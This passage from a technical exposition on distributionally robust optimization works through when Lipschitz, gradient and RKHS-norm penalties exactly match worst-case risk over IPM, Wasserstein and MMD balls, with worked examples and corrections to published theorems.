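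In the printed theorem, the exact penalty equals Θ(h), but it should equal εΘ(h). The sentence introducing the theorem includes the factor ε, and the proof in Husain's supplement derives the condition for εΘ(h). The factor is missing from the theorem as stated in the supplement and as reprinted in Husain's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Generative Models and Robustness via Regularization* (2021). The printed version cannot be right for small balls, because the exact penalty never exceeds εΘ(h). At ε = 0.1, it could equal Θ(h) only if both were zero.

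The introduction to the theorem also calls it a condition for equality "for all ε > 0". This must mean we can apply the condition at each radius separately, with a different μ each time. A bounded loss with a positive penalty cannot satisfy the condition at every radius, because the adversary's gain eventually stops growing.

### What changes as the ball grows

The worst-case risk is a concave function of the radius. Suppose Q₀ is a distribution within ε₀ of P, and Q₁ is one within ε₁. For every test function, the gap between their equal mixture and P is the average of the gaps for Q₀ and Q₁, so the mixture lies within (ε₀ + ε₁)/2 of P. Its expected loss is also the average of theirs. Since this holds for every such Q₀ and Q₁, the worst-case risk at the middle radius is at least the average of the worst-case risks at ε₀ and ε₁. The same argument works for mixtures in other proportions.

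Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mix transport plans to prove that the worst-case risk is concave in the radius for balls based on a transport cost. They then derive the main duality formula for Wasserstein balls using convex analysis in the radius alone. For the p-Wasserstein distance, their cost is the p-th power of the distance, so the worst-case risk is concave in εᵖ but not necessarily in ε. For example, if P puts all its mass at 0 and h(x) = x², the worst-case risk over a 2-Wasserstein ball is ε², which curves upwards in ε.

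Concavity alone does not give a penalty proportional to the radius. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a normal P and a linear loss, the worst-case excess over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r is √(2r) times the standard deviation of the loss. This is concave in r, but its slope at r = 0 is infinite, so no finite multiple of r can bound it. By contrast, for an IPM ball of radius ε, εΘ(h) is an upper bound on the worst-case excess at every radius.

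Because the gain is concave in the radius and starts at zero, **a penalty that is tight at one radius is tight at every smaller one.** Suppose the penalty is tight at radius 0.5, where Q is a worst-case distribution. For radius 0.2, the adversary can mix 40 per cent of Q with 60 per cent of P. This scales both the distance from P and the gain to 40 per cent of their original values, so the distance is 0.2 and the gain is 0.2Θ(h), which equals the penalty at that radius. The penalty for each loss is therefore tight up to a threshold radius and loose beyond it.

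The threshold can be zero. Let h(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, let P put all its mass at 0, and use the 1-Wasserstein distance. The penalty uses the steepest slope of h, which is 2 at x = 1, but P has no mass near 1 for the adversary to move. Moving mass from 0 increases h by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the penalty is twice the true worst-case increase at every radius up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the loss is 0 at the single sample point and 1 everywhere else. With any positive radius, the adversary can move all the mass by a tiny amount and raise the risk from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant is infinite, so the simple bound is infinite too and puts no limit on the risk. A loss that counts classification errors has such jumps at the boundary between classes.

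At the other end, the expected loss can never exceed sup h, which limits the adversary's gain to sup h − E_P[h]. The penalty passes this ceiling when

ε > (sup h − E_P[h]) / Θ(h),

and beyond that radius it is certainly loose. For example, suppose a loss has a maximum of 1, a training average of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 3. Its Wasserstein penalty is loose for every radius above 0.3. If the average were 0.7, the limit would be 0.1, since a model that already does badly leaves the adversary less to gain. Any bounded loss with a positive penalty has such a limit, whatever the IPM.

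On two points, the limit is the threshold 1 − p. With more points, the penalty can become loose earlier. In one example, three points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have losses 0, 1 and 2, and P puts all its mass at 0. The Lipschitz constant is 1. Up to ε = 1, the adversary moves mass from 0 to 1 and gains one unit of loss per unit of distance, so the penalty is tight. After that, the best remaining move is from 1 to 3, which gains one unit of loss for two units of distance. At ε = 2, the gain is 1.5, while the penalty and the ceiling are both 2.

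The difference follows from Husain's Lemma 2, which describes the exact penalty as the largest subadditive function below both the simple penalty and the ceiling. If the smaller of those two is itself subadditive, the exact penalty equals it. This happens on two points, where the adversary's gain is the smaller of εΔ and (1 − p)Δ, but not on the three points with ε = 2. There, the losses (0, 1, 2) are the sum of (0, 0.5, 0.5), which has a ceiling of 0.5, and (0, 0.5, 1.5), which has a penalty of 2 × 0.5 = 1. These two values total 1.5, while the smaller of the penalty and the ceiling for the original losses is 2.

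Husain also notes that if the simple penalty is below the ceiling for every function at some radius, then it is tight for every function at that radius. On two points, this condition holds when ε is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p. For the Wasserstein distance on an interval, it fails at every positive radius, because a rapid, shallow wave has a small range and a large Lipschitz constant. We therefore have to check tightness for a particular loss or a restricted class of losses.

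### Critics in generative adversarial networks

The critic loss in Theorem 2 resembles the one used to train some GANs. According to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a GAN based on an f-divergence uses a binary classifier as its discriminator, while a GAN based on an IPM uses a critic that outputs an unrestricted number. The Wasserstein GAN and the MMD-GAN are of the second kind. Let R be the distribution of real data and G the distribution of generated data. A regularized critic g minimizes E_G[g] − E_R[g] + εΘ(g), where the first two terms favor scoring real data above generated data and the last term penalizes roughness.

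Husain's Corollary 2 applies to a function h that minimizes this critic loss, provided the test class contains −g along with every g. When the real data shift within an IPM ball of radius ε, the lowest mean score of h is exactly E_R[h] − εΘ(h), and when the generated data shift within such a ball, the highest is exactly E_G[h] + εΘ(h). The simple bound already gives these limits for any function, and the corollary adds that h reaches them. Reaching them does not suggest that h is robust, since no other function with the same Θ can lose more of its mean score.

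Husain's reading of the corollary, that the learned classifier stays positive around the real data (R) and negative around the generated data (G), does not follow at the full radius. The minimum of the critic loss is 0, so a minimizer h satisfies E_R[h] − E_G[h] = εΘ(h), and its lowest mean score over the ball around R equals its mean score on G. A minimizer with a positive penalty exists only when G lies exactly ε from R, in which case the ball contains G.

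On the two-point space {0, 1}, let R(1) = 0.8, G(1) = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. The critic h(x) = x − 0.55 has mean 0.25 on real data and −0.25 on generated data. Moving probability 0.5 from 1 to 0 turns R into G and lowers the mean score to −0.25. The sign of the mean score is therefore guaranteed only for shifts smaller than half the radius. It stays positive if R shifts by less than 0.25 and negative if G shifts by less than 0.25.

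Many GANs penalize a squared quantity, such as the mean squared gradient of the critic. Doubling the critic then quadruples the penalty, so the minimization can have a non-constant solution whatever the distance between R and G. If the penalty is a multiple of Θ(g)², the best critic for a given value of Θ(g) is still the one with the largest gap, so the solution is again a multiple of an optimal critic between G and R. If d is the distance between them, the simple bound on the mean score is exact for shifts up to d. With the zero point midway between the two means, the mean score keeps its sign for shifts smaller than d/2. As the generator improves, d shrinks, so the guarantee covers only smaller shifts.

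Theorem 3 is about the objective that trains the generator. An f-GAN measures how far the generated data are from the real data by

sup { E_R[h] − E_G[φ*(h)] : h in H },

where H is the set of discriminators and φ* is the convex conjugate of the function φ that defines an f-divergence. The generator tries to make this value small. As noted earlier, a shift of the real data within an IPM ball raises it by at most ε times the largest Θ(h) in H. The proof fixes a discriminator, applies the simple bound to E_R[h], which is the only term that involves the real data, and then takes the supremum over H. For instance, if every discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and the objective is 0.3, then no 1-Wasserstein shift of up to 0.1 can raise it above 0.4. When φ*(h) = h, the objective is itself an IPM, and if the ball uses the same IPM the theorem reduces to the triangle inequality.

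The added term is the same for every generator, so for a fixed H, minimizing the robust bound selects the same generator as minimizing the ordinary objective. Any benefit must come from the choice of H. Restricting H lowers the added term but also makes the objective worse at distinguishing good generators from bad ones, a trade-off between robustness and discrimination that Husain acknowledges. If H contained only constants, the objective would be 0 for every generator and no shift could change it. When the discriminators are heavily restricted, a low robust objective is weak evidence of good samples.

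Theorem 3 bounds the generator's training objective but not the loss of a classifier later trained with the help of such a GAN. It therefore does not establish Husain's further conclusion that the classifier will itself be robust. Corollary 2 does not fully cover trained networks, because it assumes an exact minimizer over all bounded functions, whereas training searches over the weights of one network, using finite batches and an estimate of the penalty. If we knew the true Θ of the resulting critic, the simple bound would still limit how far its mean score could move, but the limit might no longer be exact.

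## What penalty does a Wasserstein ball give?

Over a 1-Wasserstein ball, the simple bound from the general theory adds ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss function to the training loss. To find out when this bound is exact, and what penalty we get for Wasserstein distances of order above 1, which are not IPMs, we have to look at what the adversary gains by moving each piece of mass.

### A price for distance

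The adversary moves mass from sample points z to new points z′, and the average distance may not exceed ε. This limit ties all the moves together, because distance spent on one grain of mass is not available to another. Suppose instead that the adversary may move mass as far as desired but pays λ per unit of distance. Each grain can then go wherever h(z′) − λ d(z, z′) is largest, regardless of the others. With the right price, this easier problem has the same value as the original one:

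worst-case risk = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ sup over z′ of ( h(z′) − λ d(z, z′) ) ] }.

This is transport duality. For a fixed λ, the supremum inside the expectation is the lowest function of z that lies on or above h and has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ. The formula is therefore the earlier search for the function above the loss that gives the smallest upper bound, with the best candidate already worked out for each λ. Every candidate still gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. It is harder to prove that the smallest bound equals that risk, which Zhang and colleagues derived from the risk's concavity in the radius.

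When λ equals the Lipschitz constant of h, written Lip(h), moving a point by a distance d raises its loss by at most Lip(h) · d and adds a penalty of exactly Lip(h) · d. No move increases the penalized loss, so the supremum is h(z), and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound, E_P[h] + ε Lip(h). A smaller λ gives a better bound if it raises the expected supremum by less than it lowers ελ.

In the earlier example, the losses at the points 0, 1 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2, and all the mass is at 0. For a multiplier λ, the best move has a net gain of max(0, 1 − λ, 2 − 3λ). When ε = 0.5, the optimal λ is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant, and the adversary's gain is 0.5. When ε = 2, the optimal λ is 0.5. Moving to 1 or to 3 then gives a net gain of 0.5, so the total gain is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, as we found before. The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the radius. It equals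 Lip(h) as long as the penalty is tight and is smaller at larger radii.

### Convex losses on an unbounded space

The penalty is tight at every radius if the data space is an entire Euclidean space and h is convex and Lipschitz. Kuhn and colleagues prove this in their survey and credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) with discovering the link between Wasserstein balls and Lipschitz regularization in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

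In the proof, the adversary moves a fraction q of the mass a distance ε/q in one direction and leaves the rest in place. The average distance is q × ε/q = ε for every q, and the gain is ε times the average slope of h along the path. Because h is convex, its slope never decreases along a line, and the limit of that slope in a given direction is the same from every starting point. In the best direction, the limit is Lip(h). As q shrinks, the path gets longer, so the average slope approaches Lip(h) and the gain approaches ε Lip(h).

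Suppose the loss is the hinge h(x) = max(0, 1 − x), all the mass is at x = 5, and ε = 0.1. The loss is zero for all x ≥ 1. Moving 1 per cent of the mass by 10, to −5, where the loss is 6, raises the expected loss by 0.06. Moving 0.1 per cent by 100, to −95, raises it by 0.096. As less mass moves farther, with mass times distance fixed at 0.1, the increase approaches 0.1, which is the full Lipschitz penalty, even though h is flat around the data.

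This is a weakness of the order-1 ball as a description of realistic shifts. The distributions that come closest to the worst case place a tiny share of their mass on extremely distant points, and on an unbounded space the penalty guards against these points whether or not the data source could produce them.

Kuhn and colleagues extend the result to a learner who minimizes the average of the worst fraction β of the losses instead of the overall average. The penalty becomes ε Lip(h)/β, because the adversary can use its whole budget on that fraction. When β = 1/10, the penalty is ten times as large as for the overall average.

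The argument does not require the loss to be convex. For example, h(x) = | |x| − 1 | is not convex, because its W-shaped graph has a bump at 0, but far from the origin its slope has magnitude 1, which is also its Lipschitz constant. The penalty is therefore tight, even when all the mass starts at 0.

### Losses that are not convex

When a loss is steepest somewhere in the middle and flatter far away, long journeys no longer collect the full Lipschitz constant. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, limit how much the penalty can then overshoot. They compare h with its convex envelope c, the highest closed convex function that is nowhere above h. The slack, meaning the Lipschitz bound minus the worst-case risk, is at most

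ε Lip(h) − max{ 0, ε Lip(c) − E_P[h − c] }.

We can derive this from the convex case. Since h is never below c, the worst-case risk of h is at least that of c, which is E_P[c] + ε Lip(c). It is also at least the training loss E_P[h]. Subtracting the larger of these two lower bounds from the Lipschitz bound gives the formula. If h is convex, then c = h and the slack is zero.

The slack can thus come from two sources. The envelope may be less steep than h, which adds slack that grows with the radius, or h may lie above its envelope at the data, which adds a fixed amount. If the envelope is as steep as h, only the fixed amount remains, and it is small compared with the penalty when the radius is large.

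Husain's example is h(t) = sin 2t + t with a centred normal P. The envelope c is t − 1, so Lip(c) = 1 while Lip(h) = 3, and the average of h − c is 1. At ε = 10, the worst-case risk is at least 10 − 1 = 9, and it is at most 10 + 1 = 11 because h lies below the line t + 1. The Lipschitz bound is 30, so its slack is at least 19. The formula of Cranko and colleagues limits the slack to 21. At ε = 1, however, the formula allows a slack of 3, which is the entire penalty, so it is uninformative.

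It also gives no information about a bounded loss on an unbounded space, at any radius. A convex function that is bounded above on all of a Euclidean space is constant, so Lip(c) = 0 and the formula gives ε Lip(h). Cranko and colleagues prove that, for a loss with a maximum, some distribution has exactly the slack that the formula allows. One example is a distribution P with all its mass at the maximum, since the adversary cannot gain anything there.

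They also ran a simulation with 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers, each with random coefficients and centred on images of handwritten digits. The Lipschitz bound was close to the loss under adversarial perturbations. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, so the Lipschitz bound was nearly tight for these functions. Trained models may have their steepest regions further from the data than random ones do.

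### Why bounded data breaks tightness

Pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, so an adversary who has to produce valid images cannot send a small fraction of the mass arbitrarily far away. Let x be the brightness of a single pixel, let h(x) = max(0, x − 0.8), and let P put all its mass at 0.5. On the whole line, the penalty is tight, as it is for any convex Lipschitz loss. On the interval from 0 to 1, the adversary does best by moving mass from 0.5 to 1, which gains 0.2 over a distance of 0.5, or 0.4 per unit. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the penalty is 2.5 times the true gain up to ε = 0.5. For larger ε, the gain stays at 0.2.

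Cranko and colleagues' result need not be tight for images with pixels between 0 and 1 if the adversary must stay among valid images, although they remark that it is. For example, let h(x) = x and let P put all its mass at 1. The slack formula gives zero because h is convex, but no pixel can be brighter than 1, so the adversary gains nothing and the slack is ε. Their theorem applies to a whole linear space, where brightness could rise above 1. They also suggest computing the Lipschitz constant over valid images only, which keeps the upper bound valid.

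For some losses we can compute the worst case directly, without the penalty. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if h is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball around a sample is the optimal value of a finite convex program, which can include limits on where the data may lie. The pixel loss above has this form because it is the larger of 0 and x − 0.8. Earlier methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and could miss the optimum.

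Another remedy is to measure steepness only from the sample points. The ordinary Lipschitz constant compares every pair of points in the data space, but all the adversary's journeys start in the sample. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, therefore require only

|h(z′) − h(z)| ≤ K · d(z′, z) for every sample point z and every point z′.

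The bound E_P[h] + εK still holds, and K can be much smaller than Lip(h). For the pixel loss with all the mass at 0.5, K is 0.4, which matches the true gain. For h(x) = x² on [0, 1] with all the mass at 0, K is 1, while Lip(h) is 2. The Lipschitz penalty was twice the true gain at every radius up to 1, whereas the bound with K is exact at those radii.

Chu and colleagues prove that the smaller penalty is exact if, for every sample point, there are points at least ε away to which the loss rises at an average rate equal to K or arbitrarily close to it. The adversary moves a fraction ε/D of the sample point's mass to such a point at distance D. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so D must be at least ε.

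One of their examples is a bounded, nonconvex loss that is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. From the only sample point, x = −3, the loss rises by 1 over a distance of 4. The worst-case risk is therefore ε/4 up to ε = 4. K = 1/4 gives exactly this value, while the ordinary Lipschitz constant gives ε/2. The convex envelope is constant, so it doesn't help here.

With several sample points, the condition requires the same K at each of them, which is hard to satisfy outside linear models. If each point meets the condition with its own constant, the worst-case excess lies between ε times the average constant and ε times the largest. In the pixel example with half the mass at 0.5 and half at 0.9, the constants are 0.4 and 1, so at ε = 0.05 the limits are 0.035 and 0.05. The adversary reaches the upper limit by using the whole budget to move the mass at 0.9 to 1. At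 ε = 0.1, half the budget has to go to the mass at 0.5, where the constant is smaller, and the excess is 0.07, equal to the lower limit.

### Linear models and familiar regularizers

A linear model with weight vector w predicts w·x, and its Lipschitz constant is the dual norm ‖w‖∗. If ‖v‖ is the size of a change v to the input, then ‖w‖∗ is the largest value of w·v over all changes of size 1. A change of size d therefore shifts the prediction by at most ‖w‖∗ d, and a change in some direction shifts it by exactly that much.

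In classification with labels −1 and 1, the loss is ℓ(y w·x), where the product y w·x is the margin, positive when the model is right. Suppose the adversary cannot change labels, and let K now be the Lipschitz constant of ℓ as a function of the margin. Then

worst-case risk = training loss + ε K ‖w‖∗.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove this in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* without assuming that ℓ is convex, but they need its slope to approach K for extreme margins. As printed, their condition requires this for both large positive and large negative margins, so it excludes the hinge and logistic losses in their own examples, which flatten out for large positive margins. One of the two is enough, because the adversary can choose which way to move the margin. Both losses have K = 1. Chu and colleagues add others, including a truncated pinball loss that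 is not convex.

The distance used to compare inputs determines the regularizer. The table gives the penalty for the weights (3, −4) with K = 1 and ε = 1.

| Price of moving an input | Dual norm of the weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the move | Euclidean norm | 5 |
| Largest change in any coordinate | sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso | 7 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | largest absolute weight | 4 |

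The lasso penalty arises when the Wasserstein distance counts only the largest change to any single input. The adversary can then exploit every non-zero weight at once, so a model that uses few inputs is safer. If the distance instead adds up the changes to all the inputs, the adversary changes only the input with the largest weight.

The Euclidean case is close to the support vector machine and to ridge-penalized logistic regression, but those methods usually penalize the square of the norm. When the training loss is convex and nonzero weights w minimize the loss plus ε‖w‖, they also minimize the loss plus a‖w‖², with a fixed at ε/(2‖w‖), because the two penalties have the same gradient at w. Varying the strength of either penalty therefore gives the same models, but only the unsquared penalty has a coefficient that we can read as the radius of the Wasserstein ball.

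In regression, the loss is ℓ(w·x − y), and the adversary may be able to move the label y as well as the input x. If the distance between data points is ‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|, Gao and colleagues obtain the penalty ε K max(‖w‖∗, 1). Moving the input by one unit can change w·x − y by ‖w‖∗, and moving the label by one unit changes it by 1, so the adversary chooses whichever change is larger. As long as ‖w‖∗ is below 1, the penalty is constant and does not shrink the weights. If the labels are fixed, the penalty is the ordinary ε K ‖w‖∗. If the distance is instead the Euclidean length of the combined change in x and y, the penalty is ε K √(‖w‖² + 1). These penalties apply to absolute error, the Huber loss and quantile losses.

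If a classification adversary can flip labels at a finite price κ, the simple penalty no longer gives the worst case. Under the logistic loss, flipping the label of a point with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, which is a lot for a point that the model classifies confidently. Transport duality still reduces the problem to one price:

worst-case risk = inf over λ ≥ ‖w‖∗ of { λε + average of max( ℓ(m), ℓ(−m) − λκ ) },

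where the average runs over the margins m in the sample. Suppose every sample point has margin 10, ‖w‖∗ = 5, κ = 1 and ε = 0.1. With fixed labels, the penalty is 0.5. With flips, the adversary changes the labels of a tenth of the points and gains 1.

### Squared error and balls of order 2

Squared error gets steeper without limit as the residual grows, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and on an unbounded space its worst-case risk over an order-1 ball is infinite. Moving a fraction q of the inputs by ε/q shifts their predictions by ‖w‖∗ε/q and adds roughly q(‖w‖∗ε/q)² = ‖w‖∗²ε²/q to the mean squared error. With ‖w‖∗ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 4 when one input in a hundred moves and 400 when one in ten thousand moves. Gao and colleagues state the general rule that the order of the ball must be at least the order at which the loss grows.

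In a ball of order 2, the average squared distance moved may not exceed ε². Moving a fraction q of the probability mass by a distance D adds qD² to that average, so long moves are less effective at raising the expected loss than in a ball of order 1. The duality formula is the same, except that λε² replaces λε and the squared distance replaces the distance.

For linear regression with fixed labels, we can find the worst case directly. Let e = w·x − y be the residual at a sample point, and let the adversary move the input by v, so that the new residual is e + w·v. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares,

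root mean square of (e + w·v) ≤ root mean square of e + root mean square of w·v.

The last term is at most ε‖w‖∗, because |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖∗‖v‖ and the root mean square of ‖v‖ is at most ε. The adversary can reach equality by moving each input in the most effective direction, over a distance proportional to the size of its residual. All the residuals then grow by the same factor. Hence

worst-case risk = ( √(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖∗ )².

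With a mean squared error of 1, ‖w‖∗ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case risk is (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. If four sample points have residuals 2, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the adversary reaches this risk by moving only the first input, by 0.2. The average squared distance is then 0.04/4 = 0.01 = ε², the most the ball allows. The first point's residual grows from 2 to 2.4, and the mean squared error becomes 5.76/4 = 1.44.

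Minimizing this worst-case risk is the same as minimizing its square root, which is the root mean squared error plus ε‖w‖∗. When ‖·‖∗ is the ℓ1 norm, as in the lasso, this is the square-root lasso. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best penalty strength for such methods does not depend on the noise level of the data, unlike for the ordinary lasso.

The formula generalizes to any loss that is the r-th power of a non-negative function ψ, over a ball of the same order r. If K is the Lipschitz constant of ψ measured from the sample points, the worst-case risk is at most ((mean loss)^(1/r) + Kε)^r. Equality needs a condition like the one for order 1, which linear models with a squared hinge loss also satisfy.

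Ordinary ridge regression, with its squared norm, also has an exact counterpart, but it requires an unusual price. Chu and colleagues set the cost of moving a data point z = (x, y) to z′ at ‖z′ − z‖ · ‖z′ + z‖, with Euclidean norms. Far from the origin, this grows like the square of the distance, as squared error does. The residual is b·z, where b = (w, −1), and

(b·z′)² − (b·z)² = b·(z′ − z) × b·(z′ + z) ≤ ‖b‖² × cost.

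Squared error thus has a Lipschitz constant of ‖b‖² = ‖w‖² + 1 under this cost, and the order-1 penalty is ε(‖w‖² + 1), which is the ridge penalty plus a constant. The cost is not a true distance, because moving a point from z to −z has zero cost. This is harmless here because the squared residual is the same at both points, but it makes the ball hard to defend as a set of plausible distributions.

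### Smooth losses and the average gradient

Few losses outside linear models have exact formulas for orders above 1. If the loss is smooth and the radius small, Gao and colleagues show that for a ball of order p > 1,

worst-case risk ≈ E_P[h] + ε ( E_P[ ‖∇h‖∗^q ] )^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1).

The gradient is with respect to the data point, not the model's parameters. For p = 2, q is also 2, and the penalty is ε times the root-mean-square gradient norm over the sample.

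The formula comes from approximating h as linear around each sample point. Moving a point a small distance δ in the direction where h rises fastest increases its loss by about ‖∇h‖∗δ. The adversary divides its budget among the points, and by Hölder's inequality the best division moves points with larger gradients further. For p = 2, the best distances are proportional to the gradient norms.

The penalty ignores curvature, so it approximates the worst-case risk but does not bound it from above. In the regression example, the gradient of the squared residual is 2ew, and its root-mean-square norm is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The approximation gives 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, which is less than the true worst-case risk of 1.44. If the model fitted every sample point perfectly, all the gradients would be zero and so would the penalty, although the adversary could still raise the mean squared error to 0.04. When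 the loss curves downwards, the approximation overestimates the worst-case risk. With all the mass at 0 and h(x) = sin x, it predicts a gain of 2 at ε = 2, but the sine never exceeds 1.

Kuhn and colleagues give a version that is a true upper bound when p is a whole number. For p = 2, it adds a curvature term:

worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + ε × (root-mean-square gradient norm) + (ε²/2) × Lip(∇h).

In the regression example, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is 2‖w‖² = 8, so the extra term is 0.04 and the bound is exactly 1.44. For a general model, Lip(∇h) depends on the worst case over the whole data space, as does the Lipschitz constant that the gradient penalty was supposed to avoid.

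The approximation is accurate only if the gradient changes little over distances comparable to the radius and the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of the distance. The version that Kuhn and colleagues prove also requires the gradient to be Lipschitz, a condition the hinge loss fails at its kink. They warn that a gradient penalty can make training non-convex even when the loss is smooth and convex in the model's parameters, while the exact worst-case risk stays convex.

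Unlike the Lipschitz penalty, the gradient penalty depends only on the loss near the data, which reflects a real difference between the balls. In the hinge loss example with all the mass at x = 5, the order-1 adversary with ε = 0.1 could raise the expected loss by almost 0.1 by moving a smaller and smaller share of the mass further and further. In the order-2 ball of the same radius, the best plan moves 0.016 per cent of the mass by a distance of 8 and raises the expected loss by about 0.0006, which is close to the gradient penalty of 0.

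For order 1, the corresponding penalty is ε times the largest gradient norm at any sample point. Gao and colleagues prove that this largest norm approaches the Lipschitz constant as the sample grows, if the data come from a continuous density that is positive where the loss is steepest. Where the density is zero, no sample point lands. With a finite sample, the largest norm can be far below the Lipschitz constant, as it is for the hinge loss at x = 5.

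## What penalty does a maximum mean discrepancy ball give?

Over an MMD ball of radius ε, the simple bound adds ε‖h‖ to the training loss, where ‖h‖ is the RKHS norm of the loss function. Staib and Jegelka found this penalty a year before Husain's general theorem. Their geometric derivation also shows where the bound is loose.

### The worst case as a direction

Suppose h belongs to the RKHS. Its expected value under Q is then ⟨h, μ_Q⟩, and the ball contains every Q whose mean embedding μ_Q lies within a distance ε of μ_P. If the adversary could choose any function in that ball, the best choice would be to go the full distance in the direction of h:

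μ* = μ_P + (ε/‖h‖) h.

This raises the inner product with h by (ε/‖h‖)⟨h, h⟩ = ε‖h‖, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules out a larger rise. Hence

worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + ε‖h‖.

The bound is loose only because the adversary can choose any function in the ball, and most of these functions are not the mean embedding of any probability distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, the mean embedding of a probability distribution is an average of positive functions, so it is positive everywhere, while μ* can be negative in places.

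To check whether μ* is such an embedding, write h as a weighted sum of bumps, h = Σ aⱼ k(xⱼ, ·). Then h is the embedding of the signed measure that puts the weight aⱼ, positive or negative, on each point xⱼ. Multiply this measure by ε/‖h‖ and add it to P. If the result is a probability distribution, its embedding is μ* and the penalty is tight. This happens when

- the weights aⱼ sum to zero, so that the total mass stays at 1, and
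- wherever aⱼ is negative, P has at least the mass ε|aⱼ|/‖h‖ to give up.

With a Gaussian kernel on a compact data space, the penalty is tight only if h has such a measure (possibly a continuous one) and the scaled sum is a probability distribution. Different signed measures have different embeddings under that kernel, so no other measure could make the penalty tight.

Suppose the kernel is Gaussian with width 1 and h = k(1, ·) − k(0, ·), which has norm 0.89, so the penalty is 0.89ε. (Adding a constant would make h a non-negative loss.) This h corresponds to moving mass from 0 to 1. If P has half its mass at each point, moving a share t from 0 to 1 uses 0.89t of the radius and raises the expected loss by 0.79t. The gain therefore equals the penalty until the mass at 0 runs out at ε = 0.44. If all of P's mass is at 1 instead, there is no mass at 0 to move, and the penalty is larger than the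 greatest possible gain at every radius. At ε = 0.44 the penalty is 0.39, but the gain cannot exceed 0.17 because h is never more than 0.17 above its value at 1.

For h = k(0, ·), the weights do not sum to zero, because the corresponding measure adds mass at 0 without removing any elsewhere. Suppose half the sample is at 0 and half at 10. The adversary has to move mass from 10 to 0, which shifts the embedding by a distance of √2 per unit moved, so it gains only 0.71ε instead of ε. With 100 sample points, all far from one another and one of them at 0, the adversary can take a little mass from each of the other 99. Many small changes at distant points hardly shift the embedding, so the gain rises to 0.995ε. With a large, spread-out sample, the condition on total mass therefore barely reduces the gain, at least for small radii.

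A similar gap appears outside MMD balls. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) shows that a penalty of Cramér–von Mises type is a squared RKHS norm, and that the penalized risk equals a regularized worst case over a family of reweightings. The penalized risk is again only an upper bound when the worst case is restricted to members of that family that are probability distributions.

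### Constants and flat regions

In Husain's bound, we can subtract a constant b from h before computing the penalty. For a Gaussian kernel, this cannot lower a finite penalty, because the kernel's RKHS contains no constants except zero. Husain's printed MMD formula leaves out the factor ε, which the general corollary includes.

We can check that it contains none with an orthonormal basis that Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, worked out. For the kernel exp(−s²(x − x′)²) on an interval, the basis functions are

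eₙ(x) = √((2s²)ⁿ/n!) · xⁿ · exp(−s²x²), for n = 0, 1, 2, …,

and the squared norm of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients. To represent the constant 1, the power series in front of exp(−s²x²) has to equal exp(s²x²), which determines every coefficient. The odd ones are zero, and the squares of the even ones are 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. They shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Neither s nor the length of the interval affects these numbers, so a compact data space does not help.

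Steinwart and colleagues prove the stronger result that if a function in this space is constant on some open set, however small, it is zero everywhere. A hinge loss h is 0 at all points that the model classifies with enough margin. For every b, h − b is constant on that region, so it lies outside the RKHS. The penalty is therefore infinite at every positive radius, with or without the shift by b. It is also infinite for losses with a kink, because every function in the space is infinitely differentiable.

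Staib and Jegelka point out that many kernels, including the Gaussian, are universal, meaning that RKHS functions can approximate any continuous loss on a compact space arbitrarily closely. If g is an RKHS function within 0.01 of h everywhere, then E_P[h] + ε‖g‖ + 0.02 is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over the ball. But when h lies outside the RKHS, ‖g‖ grows without limit as the approximation improves, so choosing g involves a tradeoff between approximation error and the size of the penalty.

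Other smooth kernels behave like the Gaussian. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, study kernels that depend only on x − x′, which we can think of as mixtures of cosine waves with different frequencies. Under a condition on the moments of the mixture, the RKHS contains the constants exactly when frequency zero has positive weight. Frequency zero has no weight in the Gaussian kernel or the Cauchy kernel, 1/(1 + (x − x′)²), so neither RKHS contains the constants.

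One way to include constants is to add a number c > 0 to the kernel. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) describes the construction for c = 1. This leaves every MMD unchanged, since c cancels from the three average similarities (c + c − 2c = 0), so the ball stays the same. If the old space contained no nonzero constants, the new squared norm of f + b, for f in the old space and b a constant, is ‖f‖² + b²/c.

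Consider the loss h(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/2), which is 0 at the origin and levels off at 1. In the space of the Gaussian kernel of width 1, h has infinite norm but h − 1 has norm 1, so the shift reduces the penalty from infinity to ε. If we add 1 to the kernel, h has norm √2, and the shift reduces the penalty from 1.41ε to ε. The shifted penalty is the same in both cases because adding a constant to the kernel does not change the ball. This penalty is tight for ε up to 1 when all the sample mass is at 0 and the data space is the whole line, because the adversary can spread a share ε of the mass so thinly over a wide region that its embedding in the Gaussian kernel's space is nearly zero.

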